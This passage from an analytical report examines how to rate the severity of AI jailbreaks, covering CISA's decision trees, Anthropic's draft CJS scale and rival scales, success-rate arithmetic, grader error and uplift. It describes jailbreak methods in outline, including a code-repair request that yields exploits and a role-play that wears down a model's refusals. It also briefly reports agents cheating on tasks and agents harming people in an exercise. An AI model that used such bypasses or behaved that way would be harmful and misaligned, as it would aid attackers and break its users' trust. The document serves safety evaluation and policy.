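Unlike either of these, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which every path ends in an action for the system's owner to take. CISA's general version has four actions, from least to most urgent. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, "Track*" means the same with closer watching, "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible, with senior managers involved.

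Log4Shell goes through that tree as follows:

1. Are attackers exploiting the flaw? Yes, actively.
2. Can they automate the attack? Yes. A program can send the harmful text to one server after another.
3. Do they gain partial or total control? Total.
4. How much do the organisation's essential work and the public's wellbeing depend on the system? For a hospital's main records system, a great deal, so the tree ends at "Act".

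For an unimportant system, the last answer would lead to "Attend" instead, even though the flaw and its base score are the same.

CISA made a version of this approach compulsory for civilian federal agencies on June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for fixing a flaw on four questions, none of which involves its CVSS score: whether the system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain total or partial control.

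The directive uses SSVC to replace two earlier sets of deadlines. The 2019 order based its deadlines on High and Critical CVSS ratings. The 2021 order based them on the catalogue, with a flat two weeks for newer flaws and six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). CISA had therefore begun to move away from severity ratings five years before the new directive. Severity is still part of the new rules, since the question about total or partial control is a simple measure of it.

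The four answers allow 16 combinations. The worst, which includes Log4Shell on a public server, gives an agency three days to fix the flaw and check whether attackers have already got in. Other combinations allow 14 or 60 days, and the mildest can wait for the next major upgrade. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the system on one large agency, 1% of the cases needed fixing in three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

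Two old flaws from the catalogue show the difference. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software got a three-day deadline, while one in libuser, a Linux component, got two weeks. Attackers have exploited both, but they can use the libuser flaw only after breaking into the machine.

The deadlines also change with circumstances. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency may get more time if it disconnects a system from the internet. A new entry in the catalogue can shorten the deadline immediately.

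It isn't yet clear how well this will work, because agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. One difficulty is getting the answers. According to the directive, CISA publishes them for every flaw with an official public ID number, whether or not attackers have used it, except for the answer about internet exposure, which each agency must find for itself. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the actual coverage at 45.8%. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers, so it has a reason to stress the gap.

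### What carries over to AI models

Even an accurate severity score isn't enough to decide how to respond to a flaw. Nobody could tell from Log4Shell's score of 10.0 whether to install a fix within three days, unplug the server or wait. CISA had to write a separate rule for that, which relied on facts that aren't in the base score. A severity scale for jailbreaks, such as the one Anthropic drafted with its partners, would have the same limitation. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department had agreed in June on how severe Amazon's finding was, they could still have disagreed about whether it called for a new classifier or a suspension.

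CISA's shortest deadline is three days, and it applies chiefly to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic's side says the company had 90 minutes, and nobody has confirmed that any attacker had used the jailbreak. The comparison suggests that the 90-minute deadline needed a justification beyond the severity of the flaw, though it is a little unfair because switching off one hosted model is much quicker than repairing thousands of government computers.

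CVSS also does not lower a flaw's score when rival products share it, as none of its base metrics covers competitors' products. Log4Shell was in a component that a great many companies had built into their products. This would not have lowered any vendor's score, and if anything it made the emergency worse. Scored this way, Amazon's finding would be just as severe even though GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws in the code.

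The reason for ignoring rival products is weaker for AI models, though. A flaw in an email server endangers the people who use that server, and fixing it protects them even if every other server stays broken. A jailbroken model mostly endangers people who may never have used it, and an attacker can try another model if one refuses. How much good a suspension does may therefore depend on whether other models would comply, even if the severity score should not take that into account.

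## Severity scales for jailbreaks

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Unlike CVSS, it gives a finding a lower score if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Amazon, whose report led to the suspension, is one of the partners helping Anthropic write the scale. Neither CJS nor the scales other groups have proposed would have settled the June dispute, but CJS helps show what the two sides disagreed about.

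### How CJS works

CJS has five levels: Informational (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes and add up the ratings, and the total determines the level.

| Axis | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do as much | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
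| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single flaw | The technique works on many targets or for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

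Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain is about hacking, and depends on whether the output would help an experienced attacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization is mainly about how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code, but only for someone skilled at prompting the model, would rate high for capability gain and low for ease. Scorers also lower the capability gain rating if the model mixes a few good answers with many useless ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.

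Adding up ratings for such different things has some logic to it, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. That makes the scale roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. If a jailbreak works on ten times as many targets and ten times as many people can find it, the danger plausibly grows a hundredfold, which is two equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The ratings are still judgments, and Anthropic offers no measurements to support them.

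If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the jailbreak is. This makes sense, since it hardly matters how many people can get something useless. But it makes the step from zero to one in capability gain much more important than the step from one to two, because a jailbreak with even a tiny gain keeps all its points from the other three axes.

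Scorers may raise the computed level but never lower it. They might raise it because the model has produced something serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings. CVSS mostly does the opposite, starting from the worst case and letting further information lower the score. The CJS rule stops a developer from lowering a total it dislikes, although the developer can still dispute the ratings that went into it. Anthropic doesn't specify who may raise a level, or whether anyone may raise a finding that stopped at zero.

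*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples include both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless example of SQL injection, an old database attack covered in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0, and neither rating is likely to be disputed.

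### Log4Shell at different dates

In three of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component. Two are set in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large. The third is set today, when every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. That jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing and the flaw's CVSS score is still 10.0.

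A CJS score therefore needs a date, and it can quickly become outdated. In September 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gave attackers a powerful new alternative. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it can build complete cyberattacks by itself, as the first Mythos model could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

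A jailbreak's rating for capability gain makes more sense as a measure of how much an attacker would lose if the model went offline than as a measure of how safe the model is. Suppose a jailbreak got Fable 5 to build a complete attack. In June 2026 it would probably have earned a high rating. By October an attacker could perhaps have got similar help from GLM-5.3, so the rating should have fallen even if Fable's behaviour hadn't changed.

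The baseline is also open to dispute at any given time. Anthropic suggests that it might include scanners, published attack tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". It isn't clear whether this covers only what a rival model can do as sold, or also what it can do once jailbroken. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). In February 2026 it added that what is an advanced cyber capability today may later become common defensive practice.

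### Other scales

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, 2026, while Fable was still offline:

- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works only for a single exchange, or also in longer conversations and long tasks that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, with anything already available elsewhere near the bottom.
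- Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Depth is the main thing CNAS adds to CJS. AISI needed hours to jailbreak Fable for single exchanges but days for longer agent tasks, which suggests that jailbreaking a model for agent tasks is much harder. It is probably also more dangerous, because a model that stays jailbroken throughout a long task could carry out much of an attack itself. CJS counts depth only indirectly, through capability gain or ease of weaponization. But CNAS provides no numbers and no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was overall.

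CNAS also puts more emphasis on testing. It wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other companies' models before rating its severity. Nobody has shown publicly that such testing took place before the June order.

The security project 0DIN treats other companies' models in nearly the opposite way from Anthropic. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects, so a prompt that gets past the safeguards of five companies' models is rated more severe than one that works on a single model. Under CJS, if jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, the same prompt could score zero for each company, because an attacker who uses any one of the models gains little that the other four don't already offer. That would be absurd, since the prompt might have given attackers a dangerous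 ability that they had nowhere else. Anthropic could avoid the problem by excluding from the baseline anything an attacker can reach only with the technique under review.

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is a broader project from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the most serious software security risks. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8 as covering AI security problems in general, including agents that act against their users' aims and tampering with a model's training data. It starts with the risks of agents and comes with an online calculator. The project has also adopted the decision trees of SSVC, which lead to an action for the system's owner. AIVSS may be better suited to a company deciding how to protect its own agents than to a government considering one jailbreak of a public model.

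The Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the CJS axes, so the Forum seems to have kept much of Anthropic's approach. The bigger change may be in who backs the scale. OpenAI is a member of the Forum, along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic had not named OpenAI as a partner in drafting CJS.

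### Amazon's finding on CJS

Neither side had CJS in June, and the government never gave a public view on most of the CJS axes. But Anthropic's defence is fairly easy to translate into ratings, and the last column shows ratings that someone who shared the government's alarm could reasonably give.

| Axis | Anthropic's reading | The government's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because weaker models can do the same | Very large, because the technique gives access to the abilities of Mythos |
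| Breadth | Low, because it unlocks one kind of task | High, because the same request could work on almost any program |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low, because people had to turn the output into scripts by hand | High, because the request is ordinary and needs no skill at prompting |
| Discoverability | Zero, because Amazon reported it privately | Maximum, because anyone might stumble on it |
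| Level | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

The result depends mostly on capability gain, especially whether scorers rate what the model actually produced or what the technique might produce next. Anthropic has the better case if they rate the actual output, because even its small Haiku model could write the same exploit. The government's case depends on what Fable would do with harder code. Nobody has publicly tested that, and although CJS can't replace such a test, it shows that this is the test to run.

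The breadth rating for Amazon's technique is ambiguous because Anthropic counts targets as well as tasks and attack types. A request to repair code is one task, but it can be tried on millions of programs. The rating can't be zero, because zero is for techniques that work on a single flaw and Amazon's worked on several.

Anthropic's definition of ease of weaponization mentions both skill with language models and the work between the prompt and a finished attack. If scorers count all of that work, the manual steps that Katie Moussouris described after reading the report suggest a low rating. If they consider only skill with language models, the rating should be high, because asking a model to fix some code takes no skill.

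Discoverability is harder to rate, because the finding meets the conditions for both the lowest and the highest rating. A trusted reporter kept it confidential, which supports a zero. But programmers ask models to fix code all the time, so the technique was effectively public, which supports the highest rating. The case for a zero became very weak once Moussouris and Anthropic had described the technique publicly. This is a problem for disputed findings in general, because publishing enough detail for outsiders to check a jailbreak also raises its severity rating.

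Under CJS, a jailbreak that takes a long time to fix is a candidate for a higher level. Moussouris's view that nobody could fix this behaviour without harming defenders supports leaving the model alone, but it could also justify raising the level. A harmless behaviour could therefore qualify for a higher level simply because it is part of what makes the model useful.

A neutral scorer wouldn't necessarily end up halfway between the two readings. If the scorer decided that Fable saved an expert a little time compared with weaker models, and rated the capability gain at one instead of zero, the other three axes would also count. Generous ratings on those axes could then put the jailbreak well above CJS-0, even though the time saved was small.

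A score of CJS-0 also wouldn't mean that Amazon's researchers were wrong. Anthropic's July list of what Fable's classifiers should block includes exploit development, and Anthropic says Amazon got Fable to produce an exploit, so by that list a safeguard failed. The finding could still be CJS-0 because the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak on CJS

AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which its testers found within six hours in April 2026, is almost the opposite of Amazon's finding. It was universal, so it would rate at or near the top for breadth. Scorers would also have much less need to guess whether it reaches dangerous tasks, which is the main uncertainty in Amazon's finding. The capability gain is then roughly the difference between what the model can do and what attackers can already do without it.

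It is harder to judge how big the gap was in April. Anthropic had given the first Mythos model only to selected firms, so most attackers couldn't use it and it shouldn't count towards the baseline. The capability gain was large if GPT-5.5 was well ahead of every other public model, but small if one of them was nearly as good at hacking and easier to jailbreak.

The six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 bear on discoverability. Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI took about five hours to jailbreak earlier models for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so GPT-5.5 was fairly hard to jailbreak by the standards of late 2025. Davies also found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so scorers can't assume that a very capable model is hard to break.

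Six hours is far less than the months of specialist work that would justify a score of zero. AISI could still get a zero by keeping the technique confidential, which seems too generous. If one expert team can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, another may well do the same, even if the first keeps quiet. A better rule would consider how much work it would take to find the technique again, even when the original finder is trustworthy.

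GPT-5.5 apparently stayed available after a universal jailbreak was on record, while Fable went offline two months later over a technique that its developer called narrow. No government is known to have ordered GPT-5.5 offline, and in June Anthropic used it as one of the models to argue that Amazon's finding was minor.

Breadth alone did not decide which model went offline, and the government could defend treating the two models differently. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos. That amounts to giving capability gain far more weight than breadth, which CJS does only when the gain is zero. A simpler explanation may be that AISI's voluntary work with OpenAI gave the company time to deal with the fault before it became a political problem.

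### Objections to the scales

Developers wrote CJS, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported group. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors keeping their own severity scores, and would prefer OWASP or a similar body to take over. The baseline of existing tools is probably the biggest worry, since a developer benefits whenever that list gets longer. But some of the CJS draft works against developers' interests, especially the rule that nobody may lower a computed level. Moving the work to OWASP would still involve AI companies, because the founding members of its AIVSS project include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with people from NIST and the NSA.

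A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government write the scale. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. This would address the complaint about who writes the scale, but the levels would apply to models, so somebody would still have to score a particular jailbreak, and in June the government was a party to the dispute. Who scores a jailbreak seems to matter more than who writes the scale, since the two readings of Amazon's finding fall at opposite ends of CJS even though the scale's wording is the same for both.

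Another complaint is that CJS covers only cyber misuse. If a universal jailbreak also unlocked help with biological weapons, its CJS score wouldn't be any higher. Starting with cyber is practical because testers can safely run a scanner or a rival model on the same code and see whether it finds the same flaw, while the value of advice about a pathogen is harder to check. That difficulty justifies building the other scales more slowly, but meanwhile a low CJS score shouldn't reassure anyone about biological risk. CNAS's universality axis and the US proposal both apply beyond cyber.

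CJS also does not cover harm that happens without a jailbreak. When Mythos 5 agents acted against real people and organisations in AISI's July exercise, nobody had tricked them into it, so there was no technique to score. AIVSS suits such findings better because it includes agents that go wrong by themselves.

Resilient Cyber's main technical criticism is that CJS ignores what a model can act on. The same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers customers' questions. This is true, but Anthropic can't know how every customer has set up its model. CVSS leaves the equivalent judgment to the organisations that run the software. A jailbreak scale could do the same, although Resilient Cyber expects most organisations wouldn't bother. The omission matters less when deciding whether to take a model offline for everyone, because a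 company with a vulnerable agent can disconnect it from the servers, and an attacker who wants help with hacking will bring their own tools.

As with CVSS, no level on any of these scales requires a particular response, so none means that a model must come offline. This is the most important objection to using them to decide on a suspension. Anthropic presents CJS as a shared way for developers and governments to describe jailbreaks. CNAS recommends stronger and faster responses to greater risks, but doesn't say how great a risk must be to warrant each response.

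There are good reasons not to make a shutdown automatic at, say, CJS-3. A severe jailbreak that the developer can block within an hour may not need a suspension, and a fixed trigger would encourage both sides to fight over every rating. A more modest rule would bar anyone from suspending a model over a finding that scores CJS-0. Under that rule, the government would have needed in June at least one result that attackers couldn't have got from a weaker model.

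## Reproducibility

A severity rating assumes that the jailbreak works, but jailbreaks rarely work every time. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak works. They calculate this rate in ways that are hard to compare, and they count some worthless responses as successes.

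### What "it works" can mean

A tester who calls a jailbreak reproducible may mean that the same prompt works again, that the method also works on new requests, or that a different team got the result from the written report alone. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. A prompt may produce one particular answer every time but fail on any other request. An experienced tester may be able to get a model to do almost anything, wording each attempt differently, but be unable to write instructions that a stranger could follow. A prompt that always works for its inventor may fail for everyone else because the report leaves out a setting.

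Until a different team has reproduced a finding, a decision-maker is relying on the tester's word. But success on new requests matters more for judging the danger, since attackers have their own targets. The June dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about new requests. Anthropic accepted that Amazon's method worked on the code in Amazon's unpublished report, but denied that the method unlocked anything more dangerous.

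### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If a jailbreak works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
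| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A low success rate can therefore be enough for a patient attacker, who can have a script send the prompt repeatedly and needs only one good answer. This works best when the attacker can recognise a good answer. An attacker can test code by running it, but someone asking about a pathogen might get one sound answer in a hundred and have no way to identify it. Repeated tries also give the developer more chances to notice them and close the account. Long agent tasks are also harder for the attacker. If a task has ten steps, each works 80% of the time and any failure ends the attempt, only about 11% of attempts reach the end.

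The same arithmetic makes Anthropic's fix for Fable a little less reassuring. By Anthropic's figure, the new classifier lets through at most about 1% of attempts at Amazon's technique. At that rate, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, although it might be too vague to help.

Small tests leave a lot of doubt about the true rate. A jailbreak that works 69% of the time would succeed ten times in a row in about one of every 40 ten-try tests, so after ten successes in ten tries, the 95% confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values, runs from about 69% to 100%. One success in one try is compatible with any rate above 2.5%. No success in 300 tries puts the rate below about 1%, which is good but, as the table shows, wouldn't stop someone willing to try 1,000 times.

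Developers who say they couldn't reproduce a finding should also say how many times they tried. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, there is about a two-in-three chance that twenty tries will all fail. It takes about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The weak point of these calculations is that they assume tries are independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every request succeeds 2% of the time, so repeating a failed request can eventually work. It could also mean that one request in 50 always succeeds and the others never do, so repeating a failed request is useless.

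Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests of new models, describes a public contest in November 2026. In it, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, nearly everyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Many of the others may have given up early. Still, success seems to have depended heavily on who was trying and how, so the contest average is a poor guide to what either a beginner or an expert could do.

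For chemical and biological weapons, the tracker reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November, this was 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological requests to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but the table above suggests they are not negligible.

The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. This test involves no attacker making repeated attempts, but a low rate still matters because ordinary customers run the model many times. If real work resembled the scenarios, a million runs would include about 8,000 with cheating.

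Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the test.

### When two success rates can't be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established one. The established attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392, from eight tries at each of 49 settings, and counted as a success if the most promising answer was harmful. With that many tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

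Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would produce harmful answers. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one 50 times, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, an old open-weight model from Meta. They also raised the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded as harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the gap isn't exact, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

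Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the banned political activity category. When a model answers such harmless requests, the success rate rises even though the model did nothing wrong.

These problems matter when a tester or an official uses a rate to argue that one model is less safe than another, or that a fix has worked. They matter much less for a finding that claims only that something is possible, because a single verified example proves that a model can write a particular exploit.

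### Graders that count useless answers

Having experts read thousands of answers would be too slow and expensive, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. The grader may count an answer as a successful attack because it sounds compliant, even if nothing in it would help an attacker.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common graders on the same two sets of answers, which people had already labelled. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks the answer to each. It wrongly passed 5.8% of the failed attempts in one set and 3.9% in the other. The grader from the JailbreakBench project, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the harder set, which left out plain refusals, only 65% of the answers it passed were successes according to the human labels. Its overall accuracy on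 that set was 85.5%, but a grader that failed every answer would have reached 78%, because 257 of the 330 answers were failures.

The results in Schwinn and colleagues' *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) are worse. The team collected human labels for 6,642 answers and found that four graders were on average only slightly better than a coin toss at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. This was a hard test, because every answer in it had already fooled or satisfied another grader. By the paper's counts, people judged 5,205 of these flagged answers harmless. (The percentages printed next to the counts are the wrong way round, but the paper also notes that the lowest harm scores were the most common.)

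Grader error produces more false successes when an attack makes many tries. One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues studied makes up to 10,000 tries per request. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as successful attacks, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about 200 false successes, so a tester who searches long enough is partly finding the grader's mistakes.

For a single try per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect:

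measured rate = (share of real successes that the grader passes × true rate) + (share of failures that it passes × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the grader marks 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones as harmful, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, perhaps because it writes in a different style, the grader marks 90% and 30% as harmful, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, although both give harmful answers equally often.

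Graders can also be too strict. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked FAR.AI's grading system against 600 human labels. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. The group calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a field. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below that threshold. The misses are probably uneven, but a result of "no universal jailbreak found" is still slightly weaker evidence than it sounds.

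Even the human labels mostly record whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work. Schwinn and colleagues could count malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance, but their labellers were experts in red-teaming, not in weapons. Such labels are reasonable for a study of thousands of answers. A finding that might take a model offline may involve only a few dozen, and someone who knows the subject should read them or run the code.

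### When nobody else can repeat the result

An attempt to reproduce a finding may fail by chance, as the arithmetic shows, or because the model has changed. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because companies often update or retire them without notice. Timm and colleagues rewrote the jailbreaks they found in public sources because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording. Schwinn and colleagues also found that sending harmful requests frequently got their accounts suspended, which makes findings harder to check.

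In a dispute, a developer could read a report, block the prompt in it and then truthfully announce that the prompt doesn't work. The tester's best protection is to record the model version and time of each attempt, so that the developer can find the original exchange in its own logs. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which gives a tester some reason to report promptly.

The tester may also have used settings that ordinary users never encounter, such as the high temperature in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment. People who use a model through its API, the interface for programmers, can often change settings that the consumer app hides. A government tester may have the classifiers switched off altogether, in which case another government tester could reproduce the finding even if no customer could. Unusual settings don't justify dismissing a finding if attackers can buy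 API access as easily as anyone else, but testers have to report which version of the product they tested.

### What a checkable report contains

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, modelled on software security practice. The tester records the system and its version, when the flaw appeared and in which session, a description of the flaw, and the policy it breaks. For a claim about a pattern of behaviour, the tester also supplies examples, the files needed to replicate the pattern, and a statistical argument that the evidence is sufficient.

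For a disputed jailbreak, the statistical part needs to be fairly detailed. A good report would include:

- the exact prompts, or the steps of the method if the tester adapts each conversation
- the settings, and which safeguards were on
- the number of attempts as well as successes, including attempts from before the tester found a version that worked
- results on requests that the tester did not use while developing the jailbreak
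- the rule for counting a success, who or what applied it, and how often it was wrong in a check against human experts
- the complete answers, so that others can apply a different rule.

The earlier attempts matter because the best result may be partly luck. A tester who tries a thousand prompts ten times each and reports the best one will probably overstate how well it works. Running that prompt again on fresh attempts corrects for this. FAR.AI did something similar when it screened 1,500 combinations of techniques on small samples and used its full set of 360 harmful requests only on those that passed.

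A developer's rebuttal should meet the same standard, which Anthropic's published comparison of Fable with weaker models did not.

### Publishing the prompt or keeping it secret

Publishing a jailbreak lets others check it, but also gives it to attackers. Keeping it secret means outsiders must trust either the tester or the developer.

Partial publication helps a little. FAR.AI published shortened transcripts and sent the full ones privately to the companies whose models it had jailbroken. Readers can see the kind of answer the models gave but can't repeat the test. Waiting for a patch before publishing the rest is standard practice in software security, but it is less safe for jailbreaks because a reworded version may get past the patch.

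Confidential reproduction seems the better answer for serious findings. The tester gives the full report to a team that has promised secrecy, and that team runs the prompts itself. It can then publish the model version, the dates, the numbers of attempts and successes, and how it judged success, without revealing the jailbreak. The testing process that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run is similar, since the agencies would also authorise any public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk. The public would still have to trust the team, but if the team has no stake in the result, that is much easier than deciding whether to believe Amazon or Anthropic.

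Reproducing a finding need not take long. If the report includes the prompts and settings, running a few hundred attempts on a hosted model might take only hours. Experts would probably need longer to judge the answers.

### Opus 4.6 and the ten requests

In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published a test of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that was still on sale. Antipov (2026) writes in *Сыграли на чувстве справедливости*, a Russian account of the report, that the model produced explicit sexual content in response to all ten direct requests. Anthropic's rules ban such content, and TechCrunch didn't need a jailbreak to get it.

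A British researcher had also given TechCrunch a multi-step method for gradually arguing the model out of its caution during a role-play. TechCrunch reproduced the result five times and kept full transcripts, and an independent AI safety specialist who examined the testing method considered it sound. By contrast, nobody has publicly shown that a second team reproduced Amazon's finding. Ten successes in ten attempts put the success rate for similar requests above about 69%, but the five reproductions don't give a rate for the role-play method without the number of failed attempts.

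Anthropic did not take the model offline. According to Antipov, the company replied that sexual and romantic role-play makes up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude, and that bypassing the ban on it doesn't mean the protections against more dangerous requests are weak. The second point is fair, because developers use separate safeguards for the most dangerous subjects, though the strength of those safeguards would need its own test. Opus 4.7 and later models resist the role-play method. Opus 4.6 was still available on November 7, and Dubach (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives February 5, 2027 as the earliest date Anthropic might retire it.

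Leaving the model online was defensible. Adults can easily find explicit material elsewhere, and nobody will use such material to attack a hospital. The more serious worry is about children. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Age checks or a filter would address that without cutting off everyone who uses the model for programming. Reproducing the finding more times would have made it more certain but not more severe.

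The researcher had tried to tell Anthropic first, through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, and by writing to its user safety team. The researcher received only automatic replies.

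## Counterfactual uplift

A jailbreak may work every time and still matter little, because the attacker could have done the same thing without it. Uplift measures how much difference the model makes. For a given person and a given harmful task:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

The second term is the counterfactual. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually give different tools to similar groups of people and compare their results.

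Some studies divide the two chances instead of subtracting them, which can make the same result look very different. An increase from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the chance but adds only 0.2 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 70% adds 20 points but multiplies the chance by only 1.4. The second increase is probably worse if the task is stealing passwords, but tripling a tiny chance could be very bad if the task is starting a pandemic.

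### Choosing the baseline

The alternative in the formula is called the baseline, and a different baseline can completely change the answer. In an invented example, a novice with a jailbroken model has a 20% chance of completing a cyberattack.

| Baseline | Chance with the baseline | Uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the tools attackers had before | 2% | 18 points | How much has AI added to the danger? |
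| Web search | 5% | 15 points | How much does the model add to public information? |
| The same model with its safeguards working | 12% | 8 points | How much help was the safeguard holding back? |
| Another public model | 17% | 3 points | How much would attackers lose if this model went offline? |

All four figures describe the same jailbreak. Red-team findings usually concern the third row, since the tester shows that a model refused one request and then complied with a different one. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 concerned the fourth row. For a suspension, the fourth row is closest to the definition of uplift, because an attacker would turn to another public model instead.

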